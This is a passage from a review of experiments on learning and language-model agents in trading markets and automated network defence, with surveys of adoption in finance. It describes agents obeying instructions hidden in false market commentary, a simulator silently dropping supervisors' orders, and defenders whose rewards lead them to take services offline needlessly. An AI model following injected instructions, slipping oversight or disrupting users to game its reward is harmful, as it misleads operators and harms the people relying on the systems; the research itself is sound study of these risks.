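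Anand and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on this game for 500,000 rounds. The agents learned to redeem whenever θ was below about 0.56, fairly close to the efficient level of 0.5. The researchers then introduced default risk by making the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain 2θ. The average return was the same, so an agent maximizing its average return should have behaved as before, but the Q-learning agents now redeemed whenever θ was below about 0.85. Just below that point, they accepted 1 when they would have received about 1.7 on average if they had all stayed invested.

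The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops an agent from trying an action again. Suppose θ is 0.8 and an agent has correctly learned that staying pays 1.6 on average. Each default moves its estimate a tenth of the way to zero, so five in a row would lower it to 0.94, less than the 1 it gets for redeeming. The chance of five given rounds all ending in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but the agent faces this value of θ around 20,000 times in training. Once it switches to redeeming, it rarely tries staying again, so the mistake persists. Over-pruning persisted in the same way in Dou and colleagues' experiments, although it raised the agents' profits, whereas this mistake lowers their payoffs.

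The effect depended on how severe a default was. When investors recovered 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which agents stopped redeeming fell by about 20 percentage points, to below 0.77. When all investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, that point rose to about 0.95.

At θ = 0.8, the agents first learned to stay, which was correct, but drifted back towards redeeming as the rounds continued. Agents that gave more weight to recent results drifted sooner, while the slowest learners barely redeemed within the 500,000 rounds. A developer who tested the agents early could have approved them just before they began to fail. The drift is a risk of continued learning over a long deployment, not of long-term planning, since the agents' update rule counted only the current round's payoff. Freezing the policy at the right time would prevent it.

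Real investors probably would not learn this way. A Q-learning agent that redeems never observes what it would have earned by staying, but an investor who leaves a real fund can usually look up the fund's later performance. An agent that also learned from that information could correct its estimate of the value of staying. Tran and Yu found that a similar change removed apparent collusion from their Q-learning markets.

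Anand and colleagues also gave the game to DeepSeek's R1, a language model, using a separate copy for each investor. Default risk made almost no difference to its decisions, because it calculated average payoffs from the description and did not learn from losses. But for intermediate values of θ, the copies disagreed, even though all had received the same prompt. Some predicted that the other investors would stay, while others assumed the worst case and redeemed. This produced partial withdrawals that were hard to predict.

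When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, the copies settled on a common rule of redeeming if the estimate fell below a certain level. At θ = 0.55, 14 copies stayed and 16 redeemed because their estimates differed. Differences in information also stopped the Q-learning agents from all redeeming together in the version without default risk, though they still redeemed more than theory predicted.

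### Whether language models follow the crowd

Other experiments suggest that language models herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) had four models play a trading game that an earlier study had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades, receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

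Depending on the version of the game, the models followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They traded the same way regardless of their signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When they did so, they went against the crowd.

This independence was partly a mistake. The models often valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, ignoring what earlier trades revealed. In one version of the game, following the crowd can be profitable. When Hansen and Lee told the models exactly when it was, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Telling the models to act as profit-maximising professionals changed little. A firm that successfully tuned a model for profit might therefore bring back some of the herding the untuned model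 avoided.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, found that language models also produced smaller price bubbles than people did. They ran markets in which 20 copies of a model traded an asset worth 14. Prices typically differed from that value by about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 with GPT-3.5, compared with about 21 for the average price in human markets. But one of the three markets that mixed six models produced a noticeable bubble.

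Later work makes that exception look more important. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a market where six agents forecast the price of an asset worth 60. The price equals the average forecast plus 3, all divided by 1.05, so if every agent raises its forecast by 10, the price rises by about 9.5. Agents that expect a rise to continue can easily push k above 1.

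Five of the models formed bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Three others kept the price at or very near 60. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles came from models capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not to settle on the asset's true value.

However, the more capable models did not reliably stabilise mixed markets. Six different models trading together produced a bubble in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 when trading with its own copies. When placed with five copies of a trend-following model, it began to predict what the others would forecast, earned more than they did and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but it dampened the swings.

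These results conflict less than they seem to, because Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring private information to copy others, and they exclude the risk that many firms use the same model. Agents that never copy one another can still all sell at once if they receive the same information and interpret it the same way. Hansen and Lee's own experiments included a shared mistake, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards when red meant good news and green meant bad.

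### When agents share the same wrong information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market scenarios to measure how similarly they trade. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the rest matched across models. More capable pairs matched more closely, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Buying models from several companies may therefore provide less diversity than it appears to.

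The consequences follow from a standard formula. If N agents each have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, one model's variance was 0.021, and averaging more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. With 100 models, the average's variance would be about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if their errors were independent.

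Similar behaviour helped when the agents had good information. In a simulated market with one asset, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed the asset's true value more closely as they replaced more of the random traders with copies of a language model.

The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which said the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. An agent that believed this would sell at 100 even when the asset was worth 120. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

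The experiment shows that a shared source of false information can turn stabilising traders into destabilising ones. It provides weaker evidence that more capable models are more dangerous. Each simulated market used copies of one model, so the researchers didn't test whether the greater similarity they had found between capable models made markets less stable. The evidence for that similarity also came from 21 pairings of only seven models, so the pairings are not independent observations. The false commentary told agents to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measured whether models follow instructions hidden in their information. A trading firm could try to filter out such instructions, but ordinary news can be wrong without containing any.

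### Agents that learned and agents that followed prompts

Only some of these agents used RL to learn from the results of their trades. The language models received instructions and market history, but their weights did not change during the experiments.

| Study | Agents | Learned by RL in the experiment? | Could affect one another? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anand and colleagues | Q-learning investors | Yes | Yes |
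| Anand and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | No, prompted | Yes, in a single round |
| Aldridge | Policy-gradient traders | Yes | Yes |
| Aldridge and colleagues | Deep RL traders | Yes, on past prices | No |
| Hansen and Lee | Four language models | No, prompted | Yes |
| Henning and colleagues | Six language models | No, prompted | Yes |
| Saxena and colleagues | Fifteen language models | No, prompted | Yes |
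| Ross and colleagues | Language models | No, prompted | Yes, in the simulated market |

In the two experiments where RL agents could affect one another, the agents learned from immediate or one-period payoffs. These experiments show that learning agents can amplify stress without planning far ahead, but they don't show whether a longer horizon would increase the effect. The results from prompted models may also not hold for language models that a firm has trained on trading profits. Gemini 3 Flash changed its strategy within a single session just by reading the market's history, and RL could strengthen or weaken that tendency.

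The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is planning a more systematic comparison together with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will place language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market and compare how they and rule-based managers allocate money under controlled conditions. According to a project poster, its aims include identifying what makes agents behave alike, examining amplification under stress and testing ways to change the agents' behaviour. The partners plan a working prototype and a report. The project's page, last updated on 4 June 2026, lists it as ongoing and gives no results. The stated design compares language models with written rules and does not mention agents trained by RL on market rewards.

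## Experiments with learning agents that defend computer networks

Intruders can act faster than human analysts can respond, so organisations already let scripted software isolate or rebuild machines during some attacks. An RL defender would instead learn when to act by practising against simulated attacks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no RL-trained defender in production. The evidence on such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

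### A simulated network

The most widely used simulator is CybORG, the basis for the CAGE Challenges, a series of public contests. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs the contests. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, presents the fourth contest as a test of whether a team of agents can protect a network too large for a single agent.

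In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, five agents defend a military network with up to 6 servers and 10 user machines in each zone. The attacker starts in an undefended part of the network, where it always keeps a foothold, and tries to spread. Simulated users do their work, sometimes trigger false alerts and occasionally let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. Each agent sees alerts, not the true state of its machines. Analysing a machine takes two steps, removing malicious software takes three, and restoring the machine takes five.

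The reward consists entirely of penalties. The team usually loses 1 point when a user can't work, but it loses 10 points in a zone with an active mission, the same as for a successful attack there. Restoring a machine in that zone could therefore lose the team up to 50 points if the machine's user tries to work at all five steps of the restore. An episode lasts 500 steps, and an agent's score is its average over 100 episodes. An earlier CAGE contest used episodes of only 30, 50 and 100 steps, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022).

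Rice and colleagues tested the two RL defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593, so both prevent most of the damage from the contest's standard attacker. The researchers then made the attacker take control of machines faster, return to machines it already controlled and spend more of its time disrupting services. It had no new abilities, but both defenders lost about six times as many points:

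| Defender | Standard attacker | Disruptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

Even the scores against the standard attacker are hard to interpret. The simulator deducts 1 point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty that the contest's published reward tables omit. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and about 40 points of the 51-point gap between the two defenders, so the gap mostly reflects how often each one restores machines. Training is also unpredictable. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with different random seeds, its average score ranged from −317 to −190.

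### Orders that never took effect

A CAGE 4 agent can't start a new action until it finishes its current one. If a supervisor sends it an order in the meantime, the simulator discards the order without reporting an error. Rice and colleagues measured the consequences using a simple program as the supervisor. The program could see which machines the attacker controlled, and it ordered the agent responsible for those machines to restore them.

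Against the disruptive attacker, only 60.5% of the program's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL Expert took effect. When the program waited until an agent was free, about 99% took effect, and the average score was 173 points better for KEEP and 316 points better for H-MARL Expert. The program waited at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent, even when the first order had failed, so a supervisor who noticed the failure and tried again sooner would lose less.

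The program had perfect information, which no human supervisor has, and the discarded orders are a feature of one simulator. Still, the experiment shows that a supervisor who notices a problem quickly and chooses the right response may also need confirmation that the agent has carried out the order.

### How a reward can keep a service offline

Suppose an agent guards one server. If it leaves the server alone, there is a 5% chance at each step of an intrusion that carries a 10-point penalty, so it loses 0.5 points per step on average. Restoring the server prevents the intrusion and loses only 0.1 points, but takes the server offline for that step. The agent therefore restores the server at every step, and the service never runs.

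More training wouldn't help, because this is already the best policy under that reward. A shorter planning horizon wouldn't help either, because restoring is better even for an agent that considers only the current step. The designer could instead subtract 1 point for each step the server is offline, which would raise the total penalty for restoring it to 1.1 points. The agent would then restore the server only when it estimated the chance of an intrusion at more than 11%.

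Choosing these numbers is difficult, partly because their effect depends on the planning horizon. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical set of values: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring it and +0.1 for doing nothing. If the penalty for a compromised host applies at every step, an agent that looks one step ahead should restore a host when it estimates the chance of compromise to be above 55%. If the agent looks ten steps ahead, without discounting, and compares restoring the host once with leaving it alone throughout, the threshold falls to 5.5%, because the penalties for leaving an intruder in place would total 20 points. With the same reward, the agent with the longer horizon would therefore disrupt users by restoring hosts on much weaker evidence.

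### Comparing reward designs

Designers often try to prevent bad behaviour by adding more penalties. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tested whether simpler rewards work better. It compared dense rewards, which score the network's condition in detail at every step, with sparse rewards, which give points only in a few important situations.

Most of their experiments used Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 machines. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and turn order, then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. They also used MiniCAGE, a corrected and faster version of the 13-machine network from the second CAGE Challenge, with rewards adapted to that network. The table shows the average number of compromised machines per step, both overall and in the worst 5% of results:

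| Reward in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan: average | Worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | Worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 | Not tested | Not tested |
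| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |

In Yawning Titan, the best sparse reward led to about a third as many compromised machines as the dense rewards. With the dense rewards, performance also fluctuated more than 20 times as much during training. But the design that performed worst was also sparse. It penalized the agent only when every machine was compromised, which gives an agent less to learn from as it improves.

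Sparse rewards had a much smaller advantage in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two simulators. The two best sparse rewards reduced the average number of compromised machines by 4% and 9% compared with the standard CAGE reward, and their worst results were considerably worse. Results also varied more between training runs. Agents with the +1 reward kept the attacker from gaining high-level access to most of the important machines, but the attacker disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. The study's claim that sparse rewards produce lower-risk defenders therefore holds in the simpler simulator but not on this measure in MiniCAGE.

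The main score also ignores downtime, so an agent that restored machines constantly could do well on it. Bates and colleagues checked for this in MiniCAGE and found that agents with the +1 reward restored machines less often than agents with the standard reward, even though the +1 reward did not penalize restoring. One likely reason is that an agent can act on only one machine at a time, so a needless restoration lets the attacker act unopposed on other machines for a turn. This reason does not apply to the agent with a single server.

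### Common faults in the research

Many published results may be less reliable than they look. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep RL to cybersecurity, and checked each for 11 faults. Every paper had at least two:

| Fault | Papers with the full fault | Papers with part of it | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No proof that training reached a stable policy | 28 | 19 | 71% |
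| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| Too little comparison of repeated training runs | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| No remedy for information hidden from the agent | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Incomplete description of the learning task | 4 | 35 | 59% |
| No allowance for changing attackers or systems | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Unclear whether learning caused the improvement | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| Weak case for using RL at all | 8 | 21 | 44% |
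| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 41% |
| Learning task that misrepresents the security problem | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Assumptions that fail in real use | 10 | 9 | 29% |

The papers averaged 5.8 faults each, or about 3 counting only full faults. Several of these faults are failures to report something, which make a result harder to trust but don't show that the agent was bad. Only seven of the papers were about autonomous network defence. The rest covered other security tasks, such as detecting intrusions and disguising malware. The review excluded teams of agents like those in CAGE 4.

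McFadden and colleagues also showed the effects these faults can have. In MiniCAGE, where a perfect score is 0, they trained a defender that always moved before the attacker. It scored −17.2 in that order but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Real attackers don't take turns, so a defender that depends on the order of moves has learned something that doesn't help outside the simulator.

Another defender trained against an attacker that headed straight for the critical server. It scored −19.0 against that attacker and −104.1 against an unfamiliar one that tried to take over the whole network on the way. Training against both improved the score against the second attacker to −79.2 but worsened the score against the first to −40.2.

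Simplified tests can be misleading in other security tasks too. An agent that searched for a common type of website vulnerability found 88.5% of the examples on sites that didn't filter its input, but only 41.1% on sites that did.

*CybORG++* (2024) describes bugs in the simulator for the second CAGE Challenge that probably influenced what agents learned. Some defensive actions didn't work properly, only certain attacks reliably triggered a penalty, and the defender's observations missed some intrusions. An agent could score well partly by learning to exploit these bugs.

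### From simulator to working machines

Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 25 experts, divide the simulation-to-reality gap into two parts. The simulated machines, users and attackers may behave differently from real ones. The learning task may also be unrealistic, for instance if the agent can see directly which machines are compromised. Running real software on virtual machines reduces the first problem but doesn't automatically fix the second.

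In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and then tested them on a cyber range, a network built for security exercises. The range had 37 Windows and Linux virtual machines. Every 30 seconds, a defender could shut down a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network or wait. An automated attacker tried to take over machines for two hours. In some tests, simulated employees meanwhile sent emails and opened files.

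The researchers charged for the machines the attacker controlled and for those the defender had disabled. They compared two RL agents with a written rule that responded to every relevant alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people with experience of analysing security logs. One RL agent had trained with a 1% rate of false alerts and missed attacks, and the other without such errors. These are the average costs with simulated employees present:

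| Defender | Direct attacker: intrusion | Disruption | Total | Exploratory attacker: intrusion | Disruption | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Written rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| RL, trained without errors | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| RL, trained with errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
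| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, which took the quickest route to its target, doing nothing led to less total harm than using any of the automated defenders. The better RL agent prevented 1,228 points of harm from intrusions but caused 4,157 points of disruption. Intrusions would have to be about 3.4 times as harmful for that agent to break even. Against the exploratory attacker, which took over more machines, the agent was better than doing nothing, though people still did much better. Only two people faced the exploratory attacker and three faced the direct one, so the human averages are rough.

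False alerts caused much of the trouble. The better RL agent's total against the direct attacker was 5,812 with simulated employees and 3,214 without them. With employees present, the false-alert rate was about 3.3% per time step for each type of attack activity, compared with 1% in training. The agent trained without errors did worse than the written rule in every condition, so training with some errors helped a great deal. The study therefore supports the claim that RL can outperform simple automation for only one of the two agents.

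Several problems would have been hard to discover in a simulator. An early version of the blocking action also cut off a machine's alerts, so the defender stopped receiving them whenever it used the action. Simulated employees turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down. Some commands failed because a queue was full, although the researchers had assumed that every command would succeed. The attacker also malfunctioned for a while, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it until they compared the defenders' results with the results of doing nothing.

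### Learning without a simulator

Another way to close the gap is to train on working machines from the start. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes its agent as learning in "operational networks", but the term refers to an eight-machine test network with simulated users and attackers, not one that an organisation depends on.

Trial and error is slow on working machines. Running eight copies of the network in parallel for three days allowed at most about 4,100 100-step episodes of just over eight minutes each. To make better use of this experience, FOE-Dreamer learns a model that predicts what will happen next, then practises on the model's predictions. It also learns to distinguish the effects of its own actions from ordinary user activity, and to predict the attacker's next move.

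FOE-Dreamer lost an average of 48 points against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bolder one. With the same training time, the better of two standard RL methods lost 102 and 76. A written set of rules lost 138 and 88, and doing nothing lost 178 and 285. These results look much better for RL than the cyber-range results, but the two studies used different penalties, actions and attackers. FOE-Dreamer also faced the same two types of attacker in training and testing, and its training used records of what the attacker had actually done, which a real defender would rarely have.

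Even so, the agent sometimes disrupted users needlessly. When it was unsure which type of attacker it faced, it could alternate between isolating a machine and rebooting it. This resembles the restore loop, but the cause seems to have been uncertainty rather than a reward that penalized disruption too little. Du and Kiekintveld did not measure how often the agent alternated in this way.

Training this way on a real network would be risky, because the agent learns partly by making mistakes. But policies trained only in simulation can fail outside it. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early CybORG experiment in which policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in a matching network of virtual machines.

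### Provoking a defender

If a defending agent isolates machines that look compromised, an attacker may be able to trick it into causing an outage by making healthy machines look suspicious, without having to break into them. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad warn in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that skilled attackers can manipulate monitoring data so that automated defences overreact or mistake normal activity for an attack.

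The cyber-range tests provide indirect evidence for this. The exploratory attacker scanned employees' machines from a computer that the defender couldn't see or control. Even when the attacker failed to take over any of the machines, its scans triggered alerts, and the defender could do little except block connections, which disrupted users. The attacker wasn't trying to provoke this response, so one that tried to might do more damage.

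This weakness isn't specific to RL. The written rule responded to every relevant alert and caused more disruption than the better RL agent. Defensive software can also take machines down without an attacker, as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed. A learned policy could in principle become harder to provoke if it were trained against attackers that tried to provoke it. But it could also have weaknesses unknown to its designers that an attacker could find by watching how it responds. Du and Kiekintveld explicitly left out attackers that adapt to the defender, and the other experiments here also used attackers with fixed strategies.

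### Long operation without a reset

None of these experiments tested a defender that ran unattended for weeks. The cyber-range agents made one decision every 30 seconds and had a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which gave them an effective planning horizon of about 50 minutes. Each test lasted two hours before the researchers restored the network to its original state. FOE-Dreamer trained for three days, but the computer network it defended reset after every eight-minute episode.

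Unlike these simulations, real networks don't reset. Hicks and colleagues warn that fixed episodes encourage agents to pursue short-term gains, because nothing that happens after an episode ends affects the reward. Such tests would also miss an intruder who waits for months, a gradual build-up of blocked connections and disabled machines, or a slow change in how employees use the network. Sparse rewards may also work less well over a long deployment. Bates and colleagues attribute part of their success with sparse rewards to starting every episode with a clean network, which gives the agent an early chance to earn the reward.

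The researchers also tested policies that no longer changed, so the results provide little evidence about agents that keep learning after deployment. A defender that kept learning could drift towards isolating machines too readily, much as the simulated investors drifted towards withdrawing from a healthy fund.

More short tests would not fill this gap. Each type of automated defender on the cyber range ran for about 60 hours in total. A fault that occurred at random once a month on average would have had only about an 8% chance of appearing in that time, and a fault that took more than two hours to develop could not have appeared.

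## Surveys and field studies of agents in use

In the experiments on trading and network defence, researchers gave agents freedoms that real organisations may not allow. Surveys give a rough idea of how much freedom agents have in practice, at least in finance, and a few field studies describe learning agents in real systems. But most surveys count all kinds of AI agents together, so a high adoption figure may include few agents that use RL or make fast decisions.

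### How much autonomy UK firms report

The most detailed figures on autonomy come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with another UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Firms took part voluntarily and had until 31 July to answer, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, but only 105 completed the full version, which asked about agents in detail. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

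| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Take actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone in some cases but need approval in others | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several kinds of agent. Office-productivity and coding agents were the most common. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

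The 2% figure represents about two of the 105 firms. If the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly lie between 0.2% and 6.7%. It wasn't random, and the regulators present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

The figure is also a share of firms, not of trades. Two small insurers with autonomous agents would matter much less to financial stability than two large market makers, but either pair would make up the same 2%.

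The survey probably doesn't count every program that trades by itself. For decades, banks and trading firms have used algorithms that place orders without approval, and few people would call a program that splits an order into equal slices an AI agent. An RL program that times orders within fixed limits is harder to classify. One firm might report it as an agent that acts within predefined rules, and another as ordinary machine learning. The 2% figure is therefore better evidence that firms rarely let general-purpose agents act freely than that learning programs are rare in trading.

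Large trading firms also seem cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on *Financial Times* reporting.

Firms' oversight is less complete than their policies suggest, which matters most for harm that builds up slowly. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

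### Why other surveys give different numbers

Other surveys seem to show far more autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those had given them autonomy. That works out to about 58% of all financial firms, nearly 30 times the UK figure.

Much of the gap could come from the meaning of "autonomy". If it covers any agent that takes actions itself, the closest UK figure is the 46% of firms whose agents act within predefined rules, which is not far from 58%. If it means that an agent starts and completes actions with little human involvement, the UK figure is 2%. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to be sceptical of adoption claims because the industry has no clear definition and no good way to measure the return on its spending.

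The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) does define agentic AI, describing it as a system that receives a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, chooses tools, observes the results and revises its approach. Of 352 financial firms worldwide, 52% were at least piloting such systems: 29% were only piloting them, and 23% had moved on to wider use. The firms responded between October 2025 and January 2026, at least six months before the UK survey closed, so some of the difference between 52% and 80% may reflect real growth.

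The Cambridge researchers also asked 143 AI vendors about the most autonomous mode that their products offer:

| Highest level of autonomy | Share of vendors |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommends and a person decides | 21% |
| AI acts after a person approves (human in the loop) | 29% |
| AI acts and a person can intervene (human on the loop) | 26% |
| AI acts with no person involved | 24% |

Of the products built specifically for finance, 28% could run with no person involved, compared with 22% of the others. These percentages describe what a customer could switch on. A bank might buy a product that can run by itself and still require a person to approve everything it does, so the 24% doesn't contradict the UK survey's 2%. The difference suggests that technology is not the main thing holding firms back from letting agents run on their own. The report's example tasks, such as monitoring transactions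 and sorting alerts, carry less risk than placing large orders.

A survey's result can depend as much on who answers as on how the questions are worded. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Months earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of financial firms were using AI. Across the economy, large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI, so a sample with many small brokers and estate agents will give a lower figure.

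The Bank's 2024 survey found some automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The 2026 figures on agents are percentages of firms, not of uses, so comparing the two cannot show whether autonomy has risen or fallen.

### How many firms use reinforcement learning

The Cambridge survey is unusual in covering RL separately. Of its 352 firms, 66 (about 19%) used RL. By comparison, 147 used supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, and 272 used generative AI. More than 70% of the RL users spent over $100,000 a year on AI.

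Those 66 firms may use RL for something other than trading, such as choosing which offer to show a customer or tuning a chatbot. In the survey, 106 firms, about two-fifths of those that answered the question, said they were piloting or using AI for "trading and portfolio intelligence", but this category could include a program that only summarises news for a portfolio manager. Multiplying the two shares would not give a reliable estimate of how many firms use RL for trading, because firms that trade may be more likely than others to use RL.

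The figure for network defence has a similar problem. The survey found 159 firms piloting or using AI for cybersecurity, but a firm counts whether its software ranks alerts for an analyst or disconnects machines. The figure therefore doesn't contradict Rice and colleagues, who knew of no RL-trained defender in production.

In a 2023 report on machine learning in trading algorithms, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, estimated that Dutch proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, used machine learning in 80% to 100% of their algorithms. This estimate is far higher than any in the broader surveys and more relevant to fast markets, but it could include algorithms that only feed a learned price forecast into a hand-written trading rule.

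A-Team Insight, a trade publication, describes a trading system design with three layers. In the bottom layer, predictable, very fast programs carry out trades and make markets. In the middle layer, RL and other adaptive methods adjust those programs' settings, routes and timing within fixed risk limits. In the top layer, language-model agents advise traders and help them supervise strategies. If this design is typical, RL already influences some fast trading without fully controlling it, and language-model agents, which attract the most attention, are the furthest from placing orders. However, this is one publication's account, and it doesn't show how many firms use the design.

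### Dependence on the same suppliers

Firms that rely on the same suppliers can behave alike even if they give their agents little autonomy. In the UK survey, outside companies provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, ifeng.com reports.

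Language model use is also concentrated. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, and many used both. If Ross and colleagues are right, using both may add little variety.

These figures show that a shared failure is possible, but mostly an ordinary one, such as a faulty update or a cloud outage. The shared models would also need to influence trades for the herding in the simulations to occur, and most firms in the UK survey said their agents did not execute trades.

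### What traders expect

St. Clair reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) that human traders doubt agents will replace them soon, because an agent could go rogue and because relationships between people are valuable. Barnes reports in *FILS US 2026* (2026) that senior bond traders at a conference in Boston, from firms including Wellington Management and T. Rowe Price, argued that their obligations to clients must limit how far they automate.

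Traders know the work well, but those whose jobs an agent might take have a reason to stress what agents can't do. Relationships also matter much more in some markets than in others. A trader selling a rarely traded bond may have to phone several dealers to find a buyer, while an exchange can match an order to sell a popular share with a buyer in microseconds. The traders' doubts are therefore least relevant to the fastest markets, where programs replaced people years ago.

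*AI could shrink trader roles* quotes a senior executive who asks whether a firm might replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Each of the two people would oversee four agents on average. They would be on the loop rather than in it for all but the slowest decisions, and they would have to watch for rare failures, a task that people found difficult in the vigilance experiments.

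### Where learning agents have run

A few organisations have described RL systems they have used, and each agent could do very little. One example is Dynamic M-ELO, an order type on the Nasdaq stock exchange that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2023. An M-ELO order trades at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, but only after a short wait, which protects it from faster traders who know that the price is about to move. A longer wait gives more protection but can lose trades. The original version used the same wait for every stock, whereas the dynamic version uses an RL model to reset the wait for each stock every 30 seconds.

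The model cannot choose what to buy, how much to pay or how many shares to trade. The exchange's rules also limit the waits to a range only milliseconds wide. If training had gone badly wrong, the model could have given customers poor waits all day, but it could not have built up a position or sold into a falling market.

In 2020, RBC Capital Markets, a Canadian investment bank, launched Aiden, which uses deep RL to carry out clients' share orders. The client decides what to trade and how much, and Aiden decides how to divide the order and when to send each piece. Its first version aimed to match the share's volume-weighted average price over a period.

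The client's order limits the harm a fault can cause. Suppose a client wants to buy 100,000 shares at about $50. If the agent trades badly and pays 0.1% more than the average price, the client loses about $5,000. The agent could still disturb the market by buying too quickly, but it should stop when the order is complete. An agent that handles one order at a time also has little reason to plan beyond the end of that order, which is usually a few hours away at most.

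The same division of labour applies to LOXM, the JPMorgan trading system mentioned earlier. People choose the trades, and LOXM uses RL to work out how to carry them out.

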